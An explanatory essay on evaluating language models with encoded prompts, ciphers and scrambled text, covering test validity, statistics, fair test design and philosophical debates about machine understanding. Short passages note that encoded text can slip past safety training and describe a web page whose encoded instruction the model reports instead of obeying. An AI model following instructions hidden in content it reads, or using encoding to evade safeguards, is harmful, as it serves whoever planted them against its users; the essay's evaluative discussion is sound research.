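| GPT-4o | 84 | 56 | 32 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82 | 59 | 41 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79 | 51 | 34 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 54 | 38 | 39 |

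A rot-13 question requires the same knowledge as its plaintext, but a question disguised by indirect description requires more. "What is the capital of Australia?" becomes a question about a country that marked the new millennium with a "quadrennial celebration of athletic prowess". The solver has to recognise this as the Sydney Olympics of 2000 to identify the country. A person who knows that Canberra is the capital could miss the connection, so a model's failure here doesn't show that it had only memorised the familiar question.

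Distractors are a fairer test when they leave the original question intact, because the solver needs no new knowledge to ignore an added detail such as the mention of Edison. But the distractor version for Australia changes the question to whether the capital has more people than a city known for horse racing, or rivals one known for its harbour. The answer key still has "Canberra", which doesn't answer the new question, so a model that correctly replied that Canberra is smaller would get no credit.

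Gemini 2.0 Flash also failed most of the disguised questions it had written itself. Ghosh and colleagues see this as a sign of limited "self-awareness", but writing a riddle is easier than solving one because the writer starts with the answer.

### Restoring scrambled text

GPT-4 was also robust to scrambled letters. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters within each word of recent news sentences, so that "Jon Rahm won the" became "oJn amRh wno het". When asked to restore the sentences, GPT-4 reduced the number of single-character edits separating them from the originals by about 95%, even when every word was fully scrambled. Other models did much worse unless the first and last letters of each word stayed in place.

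A model that fails to restore a sentence may have misunderstood the unusual instruction rather than the text. Cao and colleagues therefore also asked ordinary multiple-choice questions about the news, with the scrambled sentence as evidence. Since a model can sometimes answer without the evidence, they used its score when random letters replaced the words as a baseline. For example, if a model scores 50% with random letters, 90% with normal text and 85% with scrambled text, it has kept 35 of the 40 points that the evidence added, or 87.5%. GPT-4's actual figure was 87.8%.

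GPT-4 also lost little accuracy on mathematics problems. When every word of the question was scrambled but the examples in the prompt were not, its score fell from 67% to 64%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 53% to 30%.

These results are compatible with GPT-4's failure to decode rot-12 because the two tasks depend on different abilities. Scrambling has no rule to reverse, so a model has to choose the words that make the most likely sentence. In one of the sentences, "on" became "no", and only the context shows which word is right. Choosing likely words also led GPT-4 to turn "chanted" into "changed" when decoding a cipher, but the news sentences were ordinary English, so likely words were usually correct.

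When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reverse the order of the words in a sequence, it succeeded 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence but only 53% when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 would probably also have restored far fewer scrambled words if Cao and colleagues had used meaningless sentences.

Scrambling also leaves the problem unchanged, so once a model has restored the words, it faces the original question, with no new clues to resolve or detours to track. This could be why GPT-4 coped with badly damaged spelling while later models did much worse when researchers rewrote legible questions.

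### Keeping the instruction apart from the message

A request to decode something contains an instruction and a message, and a model can mix them up. McCoy and colleagues observed words from the instructions turning up in the decoded text. To take an invented example, a model told to decode a message might return "Decode the letter tonight" instead of "Deliver the letter tonight". A likely cause is that language models tend to repeat words from the prompt, and these words could fill gaps where the model has read the ciphertext poorly. Testers could check this by changing "decode" to "convert" in the instruction and seeing whether the stray words change too.

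A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the message as an instruction. Suppose a user writes "Decode this", followed by ciphertext for "List three rivers". The user has asked for the plaintext, so the correct response is "List three rivers". If the same ciphertext comes with no instruction, naming three rivers is a sensible reply. If it appears in a web page that the user wants summarised, the request comes from whoever wrote the page, and the model should report it without acting on it.

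A model should not always obey the instructions it decodes. It still has to work out who is asking and whether to comply, and a test that always counts obedience as success would reward it for skipping that judgment. Robustness also includes refusals, since a model that would decline a request in plain English should decline the encoded version too. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which safety training did not always carry over to disguised text.

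## What can make an encoded-prompt test misleading?

A chatbot can pass an encoded-prompt test without decoding anything itself, for example by running a program that decodes the prompt. It can also fail a test after reading every character correctly. In both cases, the score is a poor measure of the ability the tester meant to test.

### What is the test supposed to measure?

Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, a term from psychological testing. A construct is something nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or reasoning ability. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the construct.

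*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In an encoded-prompt test, the phenomenon might be "understanding instructions", the task might be answering questions written in Base64, and the metric might be the share of exactly correct answers. Even with a sound metric, the task could measure something other than understanding instructions.

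Only 53.4% of the articles Bean and colleagues reviewed gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. Most defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and a definition of "understanding" would surely be contested too. Bean and colleagues suggest that testers without an agreed definition can at least say what doesn't count, such as repeating a memorised answer.

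Comparing scores across tests also helps. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on several tests of the same ability should agree to some degree (convergent validity), and that the pattern of agreement should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). If models' Base64 scores matched their scores on following formatting instructions more closely than their scores on other encodings, the Base64 test would mostly be measuring formatting.

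### Passing without decoding

The language model is only one part of a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot also writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and often connects the model to tools such as web search. In 2025 the writer Drew Breunig analysed a leaked system prompt for Anthropic's Claude. The prompt was 16,739 words long and defined 14 tools, and nearly 80% of it was about tools.

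Anthropic says that updates to the system prompts for its website and mobile apps do not apply to its API, which software developers use to reach the model directly. The same model can therefore behave differently in the app and through the API. If someone wants to know whether the app can read an encoded email, it is reasonable to test the app, since its tools are part of what people use. Testing a claim about the model itself requires using the API with no tools enabled, or running a downloadable model on the tester's own computer.

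Wrong answers can help show whether the chatbot used a tool. A decoding program doesn't make spelling mistakes, so the garbled replies to Carlini's Base64 question almost certainly came from the model itself. Perfect answers to long, random strings suggest that a tool was used, because even the best models tested in 2025 usually failed on those. Perfect answers are becoming weaker evidence as models improve, so switching the tools off is much safer than inferring whether the chatbot used them.

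Even without tools, a model may recognise the ciphertext from its training data. The Base64 string for "What is 2 + 3?" has been online with its answer since at least 2024, so a newer model could have memorised both. Changing the numbers would easily prevent this, but the model might still know the encoding unusually well, as GPT-4 did with rot-13. A tester therefore needs a rare cipher as well as a new message.

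A model can also answer correctly after decoding only a few words. If it decodes "capital" and "Finland" in a question, "Helsinki" is a good guess. A better question is "Which city in Finland, other than the capital, has the most people?", because a model that decodes only those two words will probably still answer "Helsinki", which is wrong. Testers can check for guessing by giving the model a plain English version with most of the words blanked out. If it still answers correctly, the question is too easy to guess.

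Finally, the prompt may name the encoding, so that the model doesn't have to recognise it. Giving the same ciphertexts with and without the name shows how much difference the hint makes. Including random strings that encode nothing is also useful, because a model that finds a message in them is making it up and may be doing the same with the real ciphertexts.

### When a test becomes famous

In 2024, "How many R's are in strawberry?" became the best-known example of an easy question that chatbots got wrong. *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that most models then miscounted letters about half the time. The secret message in OpenAI's o1 demonstration, "There are three R's in strawberry", was evidently a joke about this question.

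There is good evidence that at least one developer responded to questions of this kind. Breunig found that Claude 3.7's system prompt included an instruction to number every letter before giving a count. It also included one to quote each premise of a classic puzzle before solving it, because people often fool chatbots by changing one detail of a familiar puzzle. Anyone testing the app would have been testing the model together with these instructions.

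Claude 4's system prompt no longer included either instruction, yet the model still counted the R's in "strawberry" correctly. Breunig infers from the missing text that Anthropic almost certainly trained the behaviour into the model, which is plausible but leaves open what the model learned. It may have learned to number letters, which would be a real improvement because it could then count them in any word, or it may have learned only that "strawberry" has three R's, in which case the question no longer tests counting.

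Asking about other words helps tell these apart. In June 2026, Yank-Jacobs reported that Google's AI Overview, the automatic summary above its search results, still contained the claim that there were P's in "Google". This shows that fixing one famous question doesn't fix every product, although a search summary may not use the company's strongest model.

The programmer Simon Willison uses a similar informal test, in which he asks each new model to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) argued that a developer who trained for the test would get caught, because the model would be noticeably worse at drawing other animals on other vehicles.

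Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran that check on seven models. Each model drew every combination of eight animals and six vehicles three times, for 1,008 images in total, and another model rated the images from 1 to 5. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. Because it might be hard to draw, Castillo also estimated whether any model drew it better than expected, given the model's other drawings and the difficulty of the combination. None did by a statistically significant margin.

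A test's fame alone therefore doesn't prove that developers have trained for it. But the margins of error in Castillo's comparison averaged about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, so it could have missed a small boost. The comparison also can't detect whether a developer trained its model on drawings of this general type, since all 48 combinations would improve together.

A model that can decode a famous rot-13 sentence but not a new one has probably memorised the sentence. A model that decodes new rot-13 sentences but fails when the letters are shifted by 8 places instead of 13 has learned rot-13 but not shift ciphers in general. If a model can decode ciphers that the tester has just invented, its success may still come from special training, but that training has taught it a general skill.

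### Failing for reasons other than ability

A model's tokens can hide the individual letters that a cipher changes. Testers can put a space between all the letters of the ciphertext, so that each is more likely to be a separate token. The spaces may cause problems too, as the dashes in one linguistics experiment seemed to, and asking the plain question with spaced letters helps check for this. If only the encoded version improves, the original tokens were probably part of the problem. Without that comparison, it is too early to assume so, since Xu and Ma, in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, list a model's architecture and training data as rival explanations for mistakes in counting letters.

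Encoding also makes a prompt longer. A 600-character question becomes 800 characters in Base64. If plain English averages four characters per token and Base64 averages two, the question grows from 150 tokens to 400. Some of the drop in a model's score could come from the extra length. To check, the tester can ask the question in plain English and add enough unrelated ciphertext to match the length of the encoded prompt.

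Answers to encoded prompts also take more tokens. DeepSeek's model decoded the 51 letters of Sweigart's rot-13 message one by one. If each conversion takes six tokens, that message needs about 300, and a 500-letter message would need 3,000 before any checking. A 2,000-token limit would cut the model off partway through the longer message, and the tester might record a decoding failure. Testers can avoid this by counting unfinished answers separately and raising the limit until the score stops improving.

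Safety filters cause a different kind of failure, because they can stop a model from answering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has filters that detect requests connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but harmless Base64 can set them off. Anthropic warns that hexadecimal (a way of writing data with 16 symbols) and the long identifiers that programmers use for versions of their code can also do so, because such text can resemble an attempt to disguise a request. Anthropic gives the same warning for its programming interface, so switching from the app to the interface removes the tools but not the filters. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the newer Fable 5 still had false alarms, which Anthropic was working to reduce.

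Anthropic advises users who need to include encoded text to explain how and why they are using it. This is sensible for everyday work, but in a test the explanation can give away the encoding. A tester could say that the text is part of a harmless reading exercise without naming the rule. If the model still refuses, the tester should record a refusal, not a wrong answer.

Leaving refused prompts out of the score would also be misleading. Suppose a model refuses 5 of 20 prompts and gets 12 of the other 15 right. That is 60% of all the prompts, but 80% of those it attempted. Its true score could be anywhere from 60%, if it could have answered none of the refused prompts, to 85%, if it could have answered all of them. The tester should report this full range, since the refused prompts may have been harder than the rest.

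A filter can change which model the tester is using. When the filter paused Sweigart's chat with Opus 4.6, the app offered to continue it with the older Sonnet 4. A careless tester could have recorded Sonnet's reply as Opus's.

Exact-match scoring can count a near miss as a complete failure. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least some of their scores, and 40.7% used only exact matching. It is the right choice if the plaintext is a password, where one wrong character makes the answer useless, but for a long sentence it gives a single error the same score as nonsense. Also reporting a character-based measure, such as Levenshtein similarity, solves this problem. That measure shouldn't replace exact matching, because a fluent guess can also share many characters with the right answer.

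Exact matching also penalises correct answers in the wrong format, as it did for several Claude models on *GardenBench*. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately and allowing retries, so that testers can tell wrong answers from badly formatted ones.

### How much can 20 prompts show?

Suppose a chatbot answers 15 of 20 encoded prompts correctly, or 75%. With a different set of 20 prompts it might have got 13 or 17, so testers need a range of plausible values for its true success rate. They usually calculate a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

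The Wilson interval is one that works well for small tests. It includes every possible success rate that would make the observed score unsurprising, meaning that the score is within 1.96 standard errors of that rate. With p as the observed score, n as the number of prompts and z = 1.96, the formula is:

```
p + z²/2n  ±  z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )
----------------------------------------
               1 + z²/n

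(0.846 ± 0.213) / 1.192  =  0.53 to 0.89
```

The chatbot's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. A second chatbot that gets 11 of the 20 prompts right has a range of 34% to 74%, which overlaps considerably with the first chatbot's range.

Two chatbots can differ in ability even when their intervals overlap, and comparing their answers prompt by prompt is more likely to reveal the difference. Suppose the first chatbot solved all 11 prompts that the second one did, plus four more. If the two were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of those four prompts, and the same chatbot would solve all four one time in eight, which is still too often to rank them with any confidence. A larger test narrows the Wilson interval, which runs from 69% to 80% for 150 correct answers out of 200.

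*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows why the more familiar formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, is a poor choice here. Under that theorem, averages of large samples follow a bell curve. If a chatbot answers 20 out of 20 prompts correctly, the formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%, although 20 prompts can't prove that the chatbot never fails. The Wilson interval for the same result is 84% to 100%. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for answers that are either right or wrong.

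These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Twenty encodings of one sentence are not independent, because a model that has trouble with the sentence may fail on all of them. Testing them shows how consistently the model handles that sentence, but gives much less evidence of how it would handle others.

Formal benchmarks often leave out this kind of calculation too. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

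### Designing a fair test

A fair test asks for the same things in several versions, so that each comparison can rule out one explanation:

| Part of the test | What the tester does | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version | Gives every instruction in ordinary English | The task was too hard even without the encoding |
| Decode-only version | Names the cipher and asks for the plaintext | The model could read the message but not act on it, or the reverse |
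| Encoded task | Sends the ciphertext without naming the cipher | The model succeeded only because the prompt identified the encoding |
| Rare cipher | Repeats the test with an unusual rule | The model remembered a common cipher |
| Unlikely plaintext | Uses messages that nobody would guess | The model filled in likely words |
| Tools off | Uses the programming interface or a downloaded model | A program did the decoding |
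| Program and human baselines | Has a program decode every ciphertext and people follow the plain instructions | The ciphertext was wrong or the instruction was unclear |

Here is one instruction in three of these versions:

```
plain           Write otter then invoice.
shift of 13     Jevgr bggre gura vaibvpr.
shift of 8      Ezqbm wbbmz bpmv qvdwqkm.
```

The correct response is "otter invoice". Almost any model can follow the plain instruction, so if a model gets an encoded version wrong, the task itself is unlikely to be the cause. The odd pair of words makes guessing easy to spot. GPT-4 once decoded "otters" as "others", and a model that made the same kind of mistake here would write "other invoice".

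A model that fails only at the shift of 8 may not have found the rule, or may be unable to apply it. To tell which, the tester should send that version twice, once with the shift stated and once without. The tester can also compare the score on the encoded task with the product of the plain and decode-only scores, to see whether combining decoding with following the instruction causes extra mistakes.

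A short program can produce hundreds of these instructions from a list of ordinary words, which is enough for reasonably narrow confidence intervals. Testers should use the same instructions in every version and report refusals and unfinished answers separately. Those who want to reuse the test should publish the method but keep some of the word pairs private, so future models can't learn them in training.

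## Would passing these tests show that a model understands?

Suppose that a model passes a well-designed test, decoding a rare cipher without tools and carrying out instructions that nobody could guess. Someone might then argue:

1. The model responds correctly to requests in disguise.
2. Only something that grasps what the requests mean could do that.
3. So the model grasps what they mean.

For short messages, the best models of 2026 come close to satisfying the first premise. The second premise is much harder to defend because it covers every system that could possibly pass, so a single counterexample, even an imaginary one, would refute it.

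A more modest premise is that understanding is the best explanation when a system passes. People normally reason this way about each other. A stranger who answers questions in French probably understands French, although they could have memorised the answers. This premise depends on how plausible the other explanations are, so experiments can strengthen or weaken it.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese, but he can use the rules, which identify symbols only by their shape, to choose which symbols to pass out in response to those that come in. To the people outside, the incoming symbols are questions and the replies are as good as a native speaker's, but Searle understands none of them. A computer running a program also just follows rules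 about symbols, so Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

Decoding fits this picture well. With a table of 26 letter pairs, someone who knows no English could turn "Fgnl urer!" into "Stay here!" without realising that it was a request to stay. Success at decoding alone is therefore weak evidence of understanding. Acting on the message seems to require more, but Searle could answer that a longer rule book would cover that too. On this view, no test of behaviour is enough to show understanding, whether the prompt is encoded or plain.

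The best-known objection to Searle's Chinese room argument, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the scrap paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that a person could memorise the rules, do all the work mentally and leave the room. He argues that this person would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

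Defenders of the systems reply can say that the person's head now holds two systems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the only reason to believe in the second system is that it gives good answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. But Searle's verdict rests on intuition, and it is hard to have reliable intuitions about someone who has memorised a rule book of that size. The second premise is false if Searle is right, but if the systems reply is right, the room is not a counterexample because something in it understands.

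### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers list every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. The machine finds the conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints the next line. It could chat sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every reply.

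Block gives the example of someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of the copier's ability. Similarly, when a chatbot runs a program to decode Base64, the correct result isn't evidence that the model can decode it unaided.

Nobody could build Block's full lookup machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 sentences. With about 4 × 10²⁶ possible substitution tables, the single sentences alone would have up to 4 × 10⁴¹ encoded forms. A model that can read messages in ciphers invented after its training is therefore not looking up whole ciphertexts in a table.

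This doesn't rescue the second premise, because Block's machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour rather than in its inner workings.

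The huge numbers also support the modest premise less than they appear to. An ordinary program with the right tables can decode all 4 × 10⁴¹ forms without understanding any of them. Once a model has decoded "List three rivers", it has a familiar request and can respond as it would to plain English. A new cipher therefore rules out a memorised answer to the ciphertext but not to the plaintext. Renamed puzzles are better in this respect because the model has no familiar wording to recover.

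### Can a model learn meaning from text?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give a different reason to doubt that language models understand. They define understanding as working out what a speaker intends to communicate from the words the speaker uses. By this definition, decoding a message does not show that a model understands it, because decoding recovers only the words.

Bender and Koller imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns and starts replying in place of one of them. Its small talk is convincing. But when the other person is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, which replied,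 "You're not going to get away with this!" They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, however much text it is trained on.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that meaning comes largely from how concepts relate to each other. A postage stamp could be a barcode, a radio tag or, for intelligent ants, a smell. It would be a stamp because of its role, which is that someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. Text contains a great deal of information about such roles because people with concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill add that meaning can grow gradually. "Water" already meant something before anyone knew about H₂O, and the discovery enriched that meaning.

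The two positions lead to different conclusions about the renamed planning problems. In the disguised version of Blocksworld, the rules in the prompt define everything that "greet" does. If a word's role determines its meaning, a model that plans correctly with "greet" understands what the word means in that problem. On Bender and Koller's view, the model has only manipulated form unless it can connect the word to something outside language.

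Some evidence favours Piantadosi and Hill. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a grid made of text. GPT-3 could then use direction words that were not in the examples, even after the researchers rotated the grid, but it could not do so when they scrambled the directions. It had apparently learned from text how the directions relate to each other.

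Bender and Koller's example from programming also looks weaker now. They thought it would be unfair to expect a model trained only on code to work out what a program outputs. DeepSeek V3 did this almost without error in Le and colleagues' test. However, Bender and Koller had already acknowledged that code collections include some inputs paired with their outputs, which give a model more than form. Their argument also doesn't cover systems whose training goes beyond predicting text, which include many current models. Van Duijn and colleagues note that models that process images, or run code and get feedback when it fails, have some of the contact with the world that the octopus lacked, though much of this feedback still arrives as text.

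Researchers still disagree. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. By contrast, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that the models' outputs have no meaning.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Another approach defines understanding by what a system can do. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) say that a system understands a subject if its average score on a set of questions about it reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer, perhaps at most one in 1,000. Answering "I don't know" to a hard question can earn a good score.

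The second condition takes many questions to check. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is ridiculous, a tester would need to ask about 3,000 random questions and get no ridiculous answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest asking for explanations, because a good explanation also answers many similar questions the tester didn't ask.

In 2024 they judged that models met this standard only for narrow subjects such as capital cities. The strict limit on ridiculous answers may still be a problem. GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of single answers wrong on Humanity's First Exam, and if one in 20 of those errors was ridiculous, the model would exceed the limit. However, many of the exam's errors involve reading images.

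Leyton-Brown and Shoham count natural rephrasings of a question as part of the subject being tested. Rot-13 is hardly a natural way to rephrase a history question, so it makes more sense to treat reading rot-13 as a separate subject. A model that fails a history test written in rot-13 may still understand history well.

On this view, encoded prompts are evidence of whether a model can notice a hidden message, apply a rule to new material, and work out what the sender wants and do it. Renamed puzzles also test whether it can use a word only as the prompt defines it. Neither kind of test shows much about whether a model can match words to objects or judge its own limits. Sweigart asked in rot-13, "Can you understand this text?", but a "yes" alone would have been poor evidence that the model could. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the difficulty of 15 questions it had just got wrong,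 including rot-10 messages, it rated each one 1 out of 10, meaning very easy.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from human-like understanding, which involves a body and experience. According to the paper, models have abilities of the first kind but not the second. Searle accepts that understanding has degrees, and says he understands French fairly well, German less well and Chinese not at all. But he holds that a computer's understanding is zero and that added ability would not raise it.

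The main objection to a purely functional definition of understanding is that Block's machine would meet it. Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept that only behaviour matters, because they think a difference with no practical consequences is not a real difference. Block, like Piantadosi and Hill, thinks researchers have to examine how a system works internally.

Examining a model's activations can produce strong evidence. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a small model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found the state of the board in its activations, and when they edited that state, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. With an encoded prompt, researchers could change a decoded word inside the model, say from "Finland" to "France", and check whether the answer changed from "Helsinki" to "Paris". If it did, that would show that the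 model used the decoded word, which Shi and colleagues' measurements could not show.

### What failure shows

Most fluent readers of English cannot decode a sentence of Base64 in their heads, even though they understand English. A model's failure to decode one therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't understand English.

Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how well someone does on a particular occasion. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers readily accept that a language model can perform well without competence, but often forget that it can also perform badly despite having it.

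In one letter puzzle that resembles an obfuscated prompt, ABC becomes ABE, and the model has to change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Models did well on such puzzles but worse when researchers reordered the alphabet. Some took this as evidence that models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the new version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which models did poorly without tools, so the failure might have been in the counting.

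Memorised answers can also interfere with a sound method. Millière and Rathkopf cite small models trained on modular addition, the wrap-around arithmetic used in shift ciphers. These models had learned a general method but still made mistakes until further training removed their memorised answers. Something similar may have happened when GPT-4 decoded every letter of a nonsense word correctly and then wrote a different word.

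Such explanations could excuse any failure, so they need limits. Millière and Rathkopf accept an extra demand as an excuse only if it lowers performance and is separate from the ability in question. Decoding meets both conditions when the test is about understanding instructions, but not when the claim is that a model understands shift ciphers. GPT-4's failure at a shift of 2 counts against that claim, because someone who understands the rule can apply it to a new shift.

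McCoy and colleagues advise finding out how a model behaves, using tests based on how its developers trained it, before asking whether it is like a person. Tests designed for people mostly check for human mistakes and can miss others, such as decoding unlikely sentences less accurately than likely ones.

A task can also look simpler than it is because people have an easy way to do it. In one test, GPT-4 had to replace each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard. A person can do this by looking at a keyboard, but GPT-4 got none of 100 sentences fully right. It still got only 12% right when the prompt listed every replacement, so not having a keyboard to look at was not its only problem.

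People make some of the same mistakes as models. Given "The mother gave the candle the daughter", they often take it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people would also "correct" odd words in a cipher, though less often than GPT-4, but acknowledge that they did not test this. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation", the habit of comparing machines with an inflated picture of human ability. The graduates who struggled with puzzles for children show why researchers should measure human performance instead of assuming it.

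### Right answers and right reasons

By 2026 few researchers doubted that reasoning models could solve hard problems. That May, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* The researchers Quanta interviewed disagreed about how models get such results and whether the method matters.

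Subbarao Kambhampati, who helped create *PlanBench*, thinks that models rely on "approximate retrieval" from their training data, a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a chain of thought works like mumbling to jog one's memory, and its content may matter little. His laboratory found that replacing a model's correct reasoning steps with irrelevant ones didn't harm its performance on a formal task. Another group found that 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps in some open models had minimal effect on the answer.

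Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the model behind the unit distance proof reasons "like a human would", and that some well-known criticisms came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models. He also thinks it is more productive to ask what models can do than to discount their results because of how the models reached them. But OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning on that problem, so outsiders cannot check the comparison with human thought.

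The cipher experiments provide some evidence for both sides. GPT-4 often reached the right rot-13 word despite errors in its written steps, which fits Kambhampati's doubts about chains of thought. But the steps helped only when they contained actual letters, so their content mattered.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that it matters whether a model reaches its answers for the right reasons, because people need to know when to trust it. Those reasons needn't be human ones. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model with its own general method of addition can add, while one that has only memorised a table of sums cannot. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, similarly wants a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

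Encoded prompts and renamed puzzles can test for this kind of reliability. The best models now do well on both, even with unusual rules and random names, which is hard to explain as retrieval of stored answers. Kambhampati could say that the models retrieve methods and adapt them, but retrieving a method that works for any rule in the prompt differs little in practice from following the rule.

Kambhampati also expects a limit, an "inference horizon", beyond which a model's training no longer equips it to follow the steps. This limit seems to be further out in newer models. Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the older critical results with current models. One way to look for the limit would be to test models on longer messages in newly invented ciphers.
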